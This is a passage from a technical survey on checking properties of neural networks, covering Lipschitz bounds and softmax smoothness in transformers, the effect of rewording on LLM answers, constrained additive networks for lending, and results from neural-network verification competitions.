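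An analyst can avoid a learned dictionary by checking the vectors in the last matrix W, one for each token in the vocabulary. Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that if these vectors spread out evenly, with an average squared cosine of 1/m, the loss due to interference should fall in proportion to 1/m as models get wider. This argument predicts an exponent of 1, and they fitted 0.91 ± 0.04 in open language models. The result indirectly supports an even spread in the last matrix, but Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis doesn't measure the intermediate layers.

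For those layers, the analyst can train two dictionaries from different random starting points and interpret only the angles that appear in both. Leask and colleagues (2025) compared two such dictionaries with 3,072 directions each. They found that 94% of the directions in the first had a cosine of at least 0.7 with some direction in the second. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so two matched directions can have quite different cosines with a third.

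## Checking smoothness

A function's Lipschitz constant measures how steep it gets, and its *curvature* is how quickly its slope changes. For text, *average sensitivity* is often more useful. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) defines it as the expected change in the output when one token changes.

The squared second derivative, a common measure of curvature that Yang and colleagues penalise, doesn't work for a ReLU network. The network's second derivative is zero inside every linear piece and doesn't exist at the creases, so the average over random points is zero however sharply the network bends. The analyst can instead use three evenly spaced points to compute (f(x + h) − 2f(x) + f(x − h))/h². Along the diagonal through (0.5, 0.5), the function f = 2x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ gives −2 for any step h. The small network g has its crease at that point and gives −20 for h = 0.1 and −200 for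 h = 0.01, so a claim about the curvature of a ReLU network needs to include the step size.

### Upper bounds from the weights

If one layer can multiply a change in its input by at most 3, and the next layer by at most 5, the two together can multiply it by at most 15. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a bound like this for any number of layers. A ReLU has a constant of 1, and a matrix's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. An analyst can therefore calculate a Lipschitz bound for a feed-forward network from its weights alone.

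A transformer adds each component's output back to the residual stream. If a component h has a Lipschitz constant of L, then x + h(x) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + L. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) uses this rule for transformers. With 24 such components and L = 10 for each, the bound for the whole stack is 11²⁴, or about 10²⁵. Even with L = 1, it is 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

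These bounds are usually far too high, because the worst cases of different layers rarely coincide. Suppose one layer turns (a, b) into (10a, 0.1b) and the next turns (a, b) into (0.1a, 10b). Each has a constant of 10, so the rule gives a bound of 100. But the two layers together return their input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. In g, the linear part 2x₁ + x₂ has a constant of √5 and the ReLU branch has a constant of √2, so the bound is their sum, about 3.65. The true constant is √5, about 2.24, because the branch reduces the slope wherever it is active.

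### Lower bounds from samples

An analyst can also measure slopes directly, by changing the input a little and dividing the change in the output by the change in the input. The Lipschitz constant is at least as large as any such ratio, but there may be a steeper slope that nobody sampled. For example, f has a slope of 1.58 at the centre of the square and its steepest slope, 2.24, at the corner (0, 0). If the sampled slopes of the 24-branch transformer reached 50, its constant would lie between 50 and 10²⁵.

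No known method closes this gap quickly for every network. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) cites a 2018 proof by Virmaux and Scaman that computing the exact constant is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as deciding whether a long logical formula can be satisfied. Tighter upper bounds exist for small networks. If a network has one hidden layer of ReLUs, a solver can go through the switch settings, as it does for monotonicity, and find the steepest slope.

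For language models, such work has covered only parts of the model. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies local bounds for selected feed-forward layers of TinyLlama, a small language model, and assumes the Lipschitz property for the full set of blocks.

### Attention and softmax

Multiplying constants requires a constant for every component, and standard self-attention doesn't have one. For example, suppose a head works on single numbers, the current token is x, and the head attends to two earlier tokens, 0 and b. (A real head usually attends to the current token too.) The head multiplies each earlier token by x to get the scores 0 and xb. Softmax turns these scores into weights, and the output is b times the second weight.

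When x = 0, both weights are ½ and the output is b/2. If b = 10, raising x to 0.1 raises the second weight to 0.73 and the output from 5 to 7.3. If b = 100, raising x to just 0.01 has the same effect on the weights, and the output goes from 50 to 73. The slope at x = 0 is b²/4, which is 25 when b = 10 and 2,500 when b = 100, and it grows without bound as b increases.

Limiting the size of the inputs restores a constant. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, quote a bound from Castin and colleagues for one head that reads n tokens in a ball of radius r:

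√3 × V × √(A²r⁴(4n + 1) + n)

Here V is the largest stretch factor of the matrix that produces the values to be averaged, and A is the largest stretch factor of the matrix that compares tokens. If V, A and r are all 1, the bound is about 39 for 100 tokens and 387 for 10,000. Raising r to 10 increases the bound for 100 tokens to about 3,470. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) also describes a bound that grows with both sequence length and input size.

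Meyer and colleagues consider the restriction harmless in practice because a model has only finitely many possible inputs, but the analyst still needs a value for r at every layer. Layer normalisation supplies one by giving every token's vector about the same length. However, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed for certification, the slope of layer normalisation grows without limit as the spread of the numbers in the vector shrinks to zero. Most software caps the slope by adding a small constant to the variance before dividing by its square root. With a constant of 10⁻⁵, the cap is about 316 for each normalisation step, before any learned rescaling.

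Softmax is much smoother. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that its Lipschitz constant is exactly ½, where many earlier papers had assumed 1 and one had claimed ¼. If an option has probability s, a small increase in its logit raises s at a rate of s(1 − s) and lowers the other probabilities at the same total rate. The absolute rates add up to 2s(1 − s), which is never more than ½. The full proof extends this bound to other common measures of distance, including straight-line distance. The constant of ½ agrees with the earlier limit of ¼ for two answers, because that limit was for a change in the margin. Raising one logit by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 changes the margin by 0.2.

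Nair also made small random changes to the attention scores of GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B, using 100 prompts from each of two datasets. The largest ratio was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B, so the sampled lower bound here is very close to the proven upper bound. The upper bound doesn't apply to attention as a whole, however. In the example above, the slope grows because b affects both the scores and the values that the head averages.

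### Transformers trained under a bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained transformers that have a finite Lipschitz bound by design. They removed layer normalisation, rescaled the attention scores, and after every training step shrank any weight matrix that could stretch a vector too far. They also replaced x + h(x) with the weighted average ((N − 1)/N)x + (1/N)h(x), where N is the number of layers. If N is 24 and h has a Lipschitz bound L of 10, this lowers the bound for one layer from 11 to 1.375, and the total from 10²⁵ to about 2,100.

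Their larger models have 145 million parameters and predict the next token of internet text:

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Tightest limit on the weights | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Looser limit | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Loosest limit | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The model in the last row also needed four times as much training text as the baseline.

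A bound of 10²⁶⁴ on a model's slope is useless for predicting what the model will do. Newhouse and colleagues cap the root-mean-square size of each embedding at 1, so two embeddings are never more than 2 apart, and the bound allows their outputs to differ by 2 × 10²⁶⁴. Yet in a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation exceeded 160. They take this as a sign that the bound is loose. It probably is, but small activations don't prove that the slopes are small. The function sin(1000x) never exceeds 1 but has slopes of up to 1,000. An analyst would have to sample slopes too, and the largest slope found would be only a lower bound on the model's maximum.

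Even the bound of 10 limits only the root-mean-square change over all the logits, so a single logit could change much more. If every embedding moves by 0.01, the root-mean-square change is at most 0.1. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one logit could change by 0.1 × √50,000, or about 22, if the others did not change.

A Lipschitz constant also means little without the margin. Dividing all the logits by 10 lowers the constant from 10 to 1 but leaves the most likely token the same. The *certified radius*, m/K, is more informative. Here m is the smallest margin between the top answer and any alternative, and K is a Lipschitz bound on each of these margins. The answer can't change within a distance of m/K from the input. With m = 3 and K = 10, the radius is 0.3. Dividing the logits by 10 changes m to 0.3 and K to 1, so the radius stays the same.

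Some evidence links lower bounds to better behaviour in small networks. Newhouse and colleagues compared two image classifiers, both about 45% accurate, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The classifier with the lower bound stayed accurate under larger deliberate changes to the images. But the two were also trained with different optimisers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bound.

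### Attention with a constant built in

Another approach is to change the attention formula. One version scores two tokens by the distance between them instead of their product. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that this version's bound doesn't depend on the size of the inputs but still depends on the number of tokens. LipsFormer (2023) scores tokens by their cosine similarity and also replaces layer normalisation. Newhouse and colleagues trained LipsFormer on their task without limiting its weights. The model reached 30.1% accuracy, and they calculated a bound of 10¹³⁰ for it.

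Furuya and colleagues subtract a small multiple of the attention output from the current token, so the new value is x − η × output. In the example with tokens 0 and b, the output has a slope of b²/4 at x = 0, so the new value has a slope of 1 − ηb²/4. Their design limits η to at most 2/b², which keeps this slope between ½ and 1. In general, the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 for any number of tokens. However, the limit on η means that each layer changes x less when the tokens are large. With b = 100, η can't exceed 0.0002, and one layer can move x by at most 0.02.

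Transformers built this way can provably approximate any function that obeys the same kind of limits, but the proof doesn't show how accurate a trained one would be. The limit of 1 applies only to changes in the current token. For changes in the other tokens, the limit is a finite constant that depends on the number of layers and the range of the inputs. An analyst needs this second constant to bound the effect of changing an earlier word in the prompt.

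None of this has yet produced strong certificates. *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026) reports that no transformer is known to have certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design for images. The paper describes Lipschitz transformers as more suitable for stabilising training than for certification.

### Distance between texts

A certificate for a language model would cover small changes to its embeddings, which are not the same as small changes to a text, because only certain vectors are the embeddings of tokens. If the certified radius is 0.3 and the nearest other token's embedding is 0.5 away, the certificate covers no text except the original. It could still guarantee that rounding errors in the embeddings don't alter the answer.

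Distance in the embedding space also fails to track meaning. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The earth revolves around the sun" and "The sun revolves around the earth". If an analyst represents each sentence by the average of its word embeddings, the distance between them is zero. "30 minutes" and "half an hour", a pair from *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026), mean the same thing but share no words. They also have different numbers of words, so there is no obvious way to compare them position by position. Newhouse and colleagues measure distance by the largest change at any position, so replacing one word can count for as much as replacing all of them.

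A distance based on meaning would be zero between two texts with the same meaning, so if the model's outputs for them differed at all, the model would have no Lipschitz constant.

### Low sensitivity in transformers

Average sensitivity avoids embedding distances because it counts changed tokens. For a function with on-off inputs and a yes-or-no output, the sensitivity at one setting is the number of inputs that would change the answer if flipped. Here are three functions of ten passages:

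| Function | Average sensitivity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the first passage present? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Are all ten passages present? | 0.02 | 0 | 10 |
| Is the number of passages even? | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The second function has a very low average, but removing any passage from the full text changes its answer. So the average can mislead in the same way as R² over random maskings.

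If a function's outputs are 1 and −1, its average sensitivity equals the sum of its squared Fourier coefficients, each multiplied by the number of inputs in its set. A function with low average sensitivity therefore can't depend mainly on interactions among many inputs.

Transformers appear to be biased towards such functions. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) compared them with LSTMs, an older design that reads a text one token at a time. When both had learned the same training examples almost perfectly, the transformers had learned less sensitive functions. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) offers an explanation. It proves that for long inputs, a transformer can fit a sensitive function only at weights where a slight change would ruin the fit. Training is unlikely to settle at such weights.

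*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a related result for transformers with random weights. When inputs are long enough, there are always some on which no single change affects the answer. The first function in the table has no such input, because flipping the first passage always changes the answer. The paper therefore predicts that transformers can't in practice learn this function for long inputs, even though its average sensitivity is only 1. The proof covers untrained models, but in the paper's experiments the bias remained after training.

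*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) finds that a bias towards low sensitivity can stop transformers from learning the right rule from noisy data. Suppose the true rule is "yes" only when three inputs are all on, each input is on half the time, and each recorded value is wrong 25% of the time. When all three are recorded as on, there is a 42% chance (0.75³) that they really are. The best prediction from the noisy records is therefore always "no", which has a sensitivity of zero, while the true rule has an average sensitivity of 0.75. A bias towards low sensitivity makes a model even less likely to learn the true rule.

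These results mostly concern simple functions of on-off inputs. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* warns that its theory doesn't by itself imply anything about real-world generalisation. Low average sensitivity doesn't mean that a model is stable when someone rewrites a question, because a rewrite changes many tokens at once. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* proposes a measure closer to this case, which adds noise to all the inputs together.

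### Rewording a question

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, on two sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, and automatic checks discarded those that changed the meaning or stayed too close to the original wording. The models answered without random sampling, so that differences between answers would come from the wording.

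Overall accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 percentage points, but for up to 23% of questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across the set. Up to 47% of the sets contained conflicting grades.

Some of these changes don't involve a right answer, because answers to the factual questions could also be graded "not attempted". On one of the factual sets, GPT-3.5 had a mismatch rate of 21.8%, but it was right on only 9.1% of the original questions and 6.8% by majority vote. Changes to or from a right answer therefore account for at most 15.9% of the questions, and the rest of the mismatches must be switches between a wrong answer and no attempt.

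Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the question. Human annotators agreed that the two versions asked exactly the same thing in 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, every model's average accuracy over the different wordings was 3.3 to 6.4 points below its accuracy on the original wording. Faulty paraphrases could explain part of a drop that small, although Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checking didn't change their conclusions.

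Thakur and colleagues report much larger effects. They tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings per problem. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems as originally worded. It solved 99.2% in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. Across all models and benchmarks, the share of problems solved in at least one wording exceeded the share solved in every wording by an average of 74.7 points.

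The size of this gap depends heavily on the number of rewordings. If a model had an independent 95.5% chance of solving each of 21 wordings, it would solve all of them only 38% of the time. Some failures may also be due to faults in the rewordings, which Thakur and colleagues checked with language models but not with people. One original problem states that the third of four books is 5 mm thinner than the second. The paper prints part of a rewording that asks how much thinner it is, and Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information. That reply was correct if the rest of the rewording didn't give the number. The average share of problems that went from right to wrong was 45.9%, and it fell to between 34.0% and 36.2% when other models did the writing, checking and grading.

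Thakur and colleagues conclude that the scores of the best models depend most on wording, because these models lose more right answers than they gain. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that starts at 95% can lose up to 95 points but gain at most 5. The two strongest models on GSM8K also solved the largest share of problems in every wording.

Neither study includes a model newer than 2025, so an analyst who relies on a current model should repeat the test. The rate at which two randomly chosen wordings of the same question get different answers, unlike the worst-case score, doesn't depend on the number of rewordings. If a model fails on one wording out of 21, the worst-case score counts the whole problem as a failure, while only 20 of the 210 pairs disagree, or 9.5%. The analyst should also ask each question twice in the same wording, to measure how often the answer changes without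 any rewording.

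## Assessing several properties together on a small model

The network that Yang and colleagues designed for banks is small enough for an analyst to impose several properties at once during training and inspect the result. Its prediction is

μ + β₁h₁(w₁·x) + β₂h₂(w₂·x) + … + βₖhₖ(wₖ·x)

Each w is a list of weights that combines the inputs into a single number, w·x. Each h is a curve applied to that number, each β is the curve's scale, and μ is a constant. For a yes-or-no outcome, the sum gives the log-odds. Every curve is itself a small network with one input and two hidden layers, of 10 and 6 units, and Yang and colleagues suggest using no more than ten curves. Training imposes five constraints:

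- The absolute weights in each combination have a limited sum, which pushes small weights towards zero.
- The absolute scales have a limited sum, which removes whole curves.
- Each curve's squared second derivative, averaged over the data, stays below a limit, so its slope changes slowly.
- The combinations all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.
- Each curve has an average of 0 and an average square of 1 over the data.

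The last constraint makes the scales comparable. Without it, training could halve β and double the height of the curve, which would make the curve look less important without changing the prediction. Because the scales are comparable, the analyst can divide each |β| by the sum of all the |β| values to get that curve's *importance ratio*.

Penalties encourage sparsity and smoothness, so the analyst has to check how sparse and smooth the trained network is. Orthogonality holds exactly because each training step rotates all the combinations together, which preserves the angles between them.

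The function f = 2x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ fits this design with two curves, one applied to x₁ + x₂ and one to x₁ − x₂. When each combination is scaled to length 1, its weights are about 0.71 and ±0.71, so their absolute values sum to about 1.41. The lowest possible sum is 1, which requires a combination to use only one input. Setting the limit on this sum to 1 therefore turns the network into an ordinary additive model, and forbidding curvature as well makes it linear.

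### When only one set of parts fits

A model is *identifiable* if only one set of curves and combinations produces its learned function. (Reversing a combination and mirroring its curve doesn't count as a different set.) Yang and colleagues start from a 2011 theorem by Yuan, which allows combinations at any angle. By this theorem, a model is identifiable if no combination is a weighted sum of the others, at most one curve is quadratic, and at most one curve is a straight line. If one curve is a straight line, its combination must be orthogonal to all the others.

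Orthogonality weakens these conditions. As before, at most one curve may be a straight line, but any number may be quadratic as long as their squared terms have different coefficients. The function f has two quadratic curves, so it fails Yuan's conditions but meets the weaker ones.

Two equal quadratic curves show why the coefficients must differ:

x₁² + x₂² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)²

The function x₁² + x₂² can also be written as ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)². Both forms use orthogonal combinations of the inputs, and any rotation of them works too, so the combinations are not unique. The inputs that give a particular output form a circle, which has no preferred axes. For 2x₁² + x₂², they form an ellipse, whose long and short axes determine the two combinations. Linear functions have the same problem as equal quadratics, since x₁ can also be written as ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂).

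Identifiability concerns the exact function, but an analyst has only noisy data. If the coefficients are 1.01 and 1, the parts are unique in theory. Yet rotating the combinations by 45 degrees changes the output by at most 0.01 when both inputs are between −1 and 1. A little noise would hide that change.

### Six simulations and a lending dataset

Yang and colleagues generated data from six formulas, each with ten inputs that had pairwise correlations of 0.5. They added noise with a variance of 1, so even a perfect model would have a mean squared error of about 1. These are the average test errors over ten repetitions with 10,000 examples each:

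| Formula | Constrained network | Same network without orthogonality or smoothness | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four curves, orthogonal combinations | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.023 |
| Three curves, nearly orthogonal combinations | 1.002 | 1.000 | 1.011 |
| Exponential of a function of x₁x₂ + 2x₃x₄ | 1.003 | 1.009 | 1.012 |
| Exponential times a square root | 1.030 | 1.035 | 1.030 |
| Linear terms plus a ratio | 1.010 | 1.001 | 1.011 |
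| Sine times an exponential | 1.027 | 1.003 | 1.012 |

On the first formula, the constrained network recovered all four curves and their combinations. The less constrained network split the sine curve between two similar combinations but had almost the same error, so an analyst could not have told from the errors which network was easier to interpret.

The constraints reduce accuracy on the last two formulas at every sample size tested. For the sine formula, the error was 1.027 with both 5,000 and 10,000 examples, so a shortage of data probably isn't the reason. The sine applies to −x₁ + 2x₃ + x₄ and the exponential to x₂ + x₃ − x₄. The dot product of their coefficients is 2 − 1 = 1, so the two combinations are not orthogonal and the constrained network can't use both. The smoothness penalty may also contribute, since the less constrained network lacks that too. The loss of accuracy is small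 compared with that of a linear model, which had an error of 1.287.

The lending example used about 1.4 million approved and 5.6 million declined applications to LendingClub, an online lender. The task was to predict the decision from six inputs. An ordinary network was the most accurate, followed by the constrained network and then logistic regression.

The trained network came close to an additive model, with one curve for each input, although it was not constrained to keep the inputs separate. The applicant's risk score had an importance ratio of 45.2%, and length of employment had 21.9%. The curves favoured risk scores of around 700 and moderate debt-to-income ratios. A lender would expect a better score always to help, so an analyst who required monotonicity would have to investigate the risk-score curve. The data record LendingClub's decisions, not whether borrowers repaid, so the curve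 describes past approvals and may be a poor guide to risk.

### How the properties help and hinder each other

Chen and Ye note that an additive model's output is monotone in an input exactly when that input's curve never falls, so an analyst can check each curve on its own grid of values instead of using one grid for all the inputs.

This shortcut can fail when the curves apply to combinations of inputs. For f, the curves are 1.5s − s²/4 and 0.5d + d²/4, where s = x₁ + x₂ and d = x₁ − x₂. If x₁ can go up to 2 and x₂ up to 1, neither curve falls. But raising x₂ raises s and lowers d, so the slope of f in x₂ is the first curve's slope minus the second's. This equals 1 − x₁, which is negative when x₁ is above 1. An input that appears in only one combination avoids this problem, so sparse combinations make monotonicity easier to check.

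Smoothness lets us bound a curve's slope between grid points. Suppose the slope is at least 0.1 at points spaced 0.1 apart, and the second derivative never exceeds 1 in size. No point between them is more than 0.05 from a grid point, so the slope is at least 0.05 throughout the grid. This argument requires a limit on the second derivative everywhere, but the network's penalty limits only an average over the data, so the curve can still bend sharply between data points.

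Orthogonality can conflict with sparsity. Two combinations that share exactly one input are never orthogonal, because their dot product is the product of their two nonzero weights on that input. A lender's model whose combinations must be orthogonal therefore can't contain both "income plus savings" and "income minus debt payments". It could replace the second with "income minus savings minus debt payments", which is orthogonal to the first but uses another input and is harder to interpret.

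It can also conflict with accuracy, because a function of two inputs has room for only two orthogonal combinations. Some simple functions need more:

x₁²x₂ = [(x₁ + x₂)³ − (x₁ − x₂)³ − 2x₂³] / 6

This model uses three combinations, and no two would be enough. Yang and colleagues suggest near-orthogonality as a compromise, but that alone wouldn't help here, because three directions in a plane can't all be nearly at right angles to each other.

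Orthogonality also depends on the units of the inputs. If an analyst measures x₂ in units a tenth of the size, its values become ten times larger and its weights ten times smaller. The orthogonal combinations (1, 1) and (1, −1) then become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which have a cosine of 0.98. The analyst should therefore choose the scale of every input before training.

### Curves for single inputs and surfaces for pairs

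GAMI-Net, a later design by the same group, avoids combinations. According to Sudjianto and Zhang, it sums a curve for each important input and a surface for each important pair, so an analyst can plot every part. It also limits the number of parts. Its *heredity* constraint restricts the candidate pairs according to which single inputs are in the model, and its *marginal clarity* constraint keeps a pair's surface from including effects of the single inputs.

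For example, if the inputs of f are independent and evenly spread, the surface should be −(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½), the pair term of the functional ANOVA, instead of −x₁x₂. The rest of −x₁x₂ should be added to the curves.

The group also built SIMTree, which uses a decision tree to sort cases into subsets and applies one curve to one combination of inputs in each subset. The group's Aletheia toolkit extracts the linear formula that an ordinary ReLU network uses in each region of its input space.

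### The star ratings

Sudjianto and Zhang proposed a template for rating such designs. A design gets four stars for a property it always has, three for one that an engineer can easily impose, two for one that an engineer can impose only roughly, and one for a property it can't have. Near-orthogonality has no row of its own, but counts towards the rating for how a model combines its inputs. These are some of the ratings, for behaviour over the whole dataset unless the row states otherwise:

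| Property | Linear model | Constrained network | Sparse ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additivity | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sparsity | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Linearity | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Smoothness | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Monotonicity | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Combining inputs | not used | 3 | 3 |
| Overall, whole dataset | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Overall, near one input | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The authors assigned the stars by judgement, not measurement, and they have no formula for combining the rows into an overall rating. Some stars are debatable, such as the three the ReLU network gets for smoothness even though its slopes change abruptly at every crease.

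The ratings also apply to types of model, so a linear credit model gets three stars for monotonicity even if training gave the credit score a weight with the wrong sign. The template can help a bank choose a type of model, but an analyst still has to check the trained model.

### The mortgage network

Sudjianto and Zhang did this for a network that predicts mortgage default. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of five units each on 16,000 loans from 2004 to 2014, half of which had defaulted. In the original data, fewer than 1% of cases were defaults, so the network's probabilities are far too high for ordinary lending. If the real rate were 1% and the sample were otherwise random, a prediction of 50% would correspond to a true risk of 1%. Correcting for this shifts every log-odds by the same amount, so it doesn't affect monotonicity or, on the log-odds scale, additivity.

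Ten ReLUs can be on or off in 1,024 combinations, but the loans fell into only 62 regions. Fourteen of these contained a single loan, only defaults, or only loans that hadn't defaulted, so their formulas had little support. Sudjianto and Zhang plotted the coefficients for the other regions and found that, as lenders expect, a higher credit score went with a lower risk of default, and a larger loan relative to the property's value went with a higher risk.

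This is good evidence about loans like those in the sample, but it isn't proof for every possible loan. The list leaves out any region that contains no sampled loans, and the slopes there could have the wrong sign. With ten units, a solver could check every possible region.

They then merged the 62 regions into three and fitted a new logistic regression to each:

| Loans in region | Share that defaulted | Inputs that stood out |
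|---|---|---|
| 5,602 | 46% | Credit score and loan-to-value ratio |
| 747 | 90% | Whether the borrower was behind on payments |
| 219 | 15% | Whether the loan dated from before or after the financial crisis |

Sudjianto and Zhang conclude that most of the original regions were redundant and that merging improved the predictions. They measure prediction quality by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulted loan as riskier than a random loan that didn't default. The merged model scored 0.8388 on test data. The paper gives two figures for the original network, 0.8316 in a table and 84.29% in the text, so merging improved the AUC only if the table is correct. With either figure, the merged model's three formulas performed about as well as the original network's 62.

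Merging can damage other properties, though. The formulas of a ReLU network always agree at the boundaries between regions, but separately fitted regressions may not. Suppose the log-odds of default are 2 − x below x = 1 and 3 − x above it, where x is a rescaled credit score. Both formulas fall as the score rises, but the log-odds jump from 1 to 2 at the boundary. An analyst who checked only the signs of the coefficients would miss this violation of monotonicity.

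Sudjianto and Zhang also converted the three formulas into a network with one hidden layer of three units, which had a test AUC of 0.8368. If those units are ReLUs, the output has no jumps, and checking the units' eight on-off combinations is enough to tell whether it is monotonic.

### US guidance on bank models

Regulation partly motivated this work. Sudjianto and Zhang quote a 2021 handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In it, the OCC told examiners to assess whether a bank's ratings of its AI models took explainability into account. The OCC withdrew the handbook in a bulletin of 17 April 2026, *Model Risk Management*.

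On the same day, the OCC and two other regulators replaced their main guidance, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls for checking whether a model's design and assumptions are sound. For some models, it suggests that "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical than evaluating the underlying theory, but doesn't specify which measures. It sets no enforceable standards, although regulators can act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. Its principles apply to credit models like those above but not to generative AI or AI agents.

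The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, gives examiners a separate framework for AI, which US agencies now call "super intelligence". The framework covers the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out and adds no new requirements, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes the framework's sample method for scoring the risk of each use. One factor in the score is whether the bank can trace an output to a reason that satisfies its legal duties, such as telling applicants why it refused them credit. With an additive model, a bank can find those reasons in the terms that counted most against the applicant.

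## Which checks are practical on a large language model

A solver could check the whole mortgage network, but language models are far too large for that, so an analyst usually has to rely on estimates. So far, a *certificate* (a proof that covers every input in a stated region) is possible only for much smaller networks or single parts of a small language model.

### What solvers can prove today

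Solver developers compete every year on a shared set of problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. This tool encloses each non-linear step between two straight lines, calculates the range the output can take, and splits the problem into cases if the range is too wide.

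The largest network, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it, each covering small changes to one image, in some cases to a single pixel. Transformers were harder, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 claims about two transformer image classifiers. In the claims it proved, each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of its range. These classifiers had at most three layers and 76,000 parameters, and used an easier step in place of layer normalisation. Llama-3.1-8B has about 100,000 times as many parameters. Another set of problems included image generators with up to 68 million parameters, some of them partly transformers, but the generators had only five inputs.

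A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result needs some caution, because the organisers penalised ACT for ten faulty answers on other problems. They also accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the designers of the transformer set had already removed the images for which they could find a counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN gave one faulty answer, on a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

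The competition also introduced a file format that lets a problem use the same network more than once, which is necessary for comparing two runs. One new set contained 50 monotonicity claims about small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50, so this set doesn't show how large a network they can prove monotone. A set about database searches and video streaming is more informative, because α,β-CROWN proved all 194 of its claims, some of which concerned monotonicity, for networks with 33,000 to 37 million parameters.

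The only networks for language were two sentence classifiers, each with about 4,000 parameters. A separate language model first turned each sentence and its rewordings into lists of 30 numbers. Each claim was that the classifier assigns the same class to every point in the smallest box containing these lists. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these claims and refuted 662. The counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, and the proofs don't cover the language model that produced the lists.

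Memory is one practical limit on verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard verification tools keep the weights and the bounds on one graphics card. The largest card in the competition had 24 GB, while the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take 32 GB at four bytes each. They adapt methods for training large models to spread the work over several cards. This lets larger networks fit in memory, but it doesn't tighten loose bounds.

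### Certificates for attention heads

An analyst can also try to prove a property of one part of a language model. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* for attention heads in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). They claim, for example, that a head keeps giving the most weight to the same token when every number in the input embeddings changes by up to ε.

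The method uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the weights on three tokens lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. The three lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token has the largest weight. Without the constraint on the sum, the first two weights could both be 0.5.

An earlier study had assigned two first-layer heads the same role of finding repeated names. With ε = 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues certified one head on all 60 prompts and the other on only one. The second head had attended to the expected token on only 36 of the unchanged prompts. The certificates don't cover any other text, because an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest other token.

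The method of Zhang and colleagues gives strict proofs for the first layer. For deeper layers and the whole model, it estimates part of the error from samples and multiplies that estimate by a safety factor, which is weaker than a proof. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, each sample took about 45 minutes, and the method certified 41.1% of cases. A search for counterexamples on the same model found none in 90.9% of cases.

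### The checks side by side

The last column gives the largest model in the studies cited, although OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini.

| Check | Access | Model runs | Result | Largest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of related forecasts | Outputs | 2 per pair, times repeats | Estimate | GPT-OSS-120B, Andrews and Sarkar |
| Search for a pair in the wrong order | Outputs | No fixed number | Counterexamples only | GPT-4, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* |
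| Rewording | Outputs | 1 per wording, times repeats | Estimate | GPT-4.1, Faghih and colleagues |
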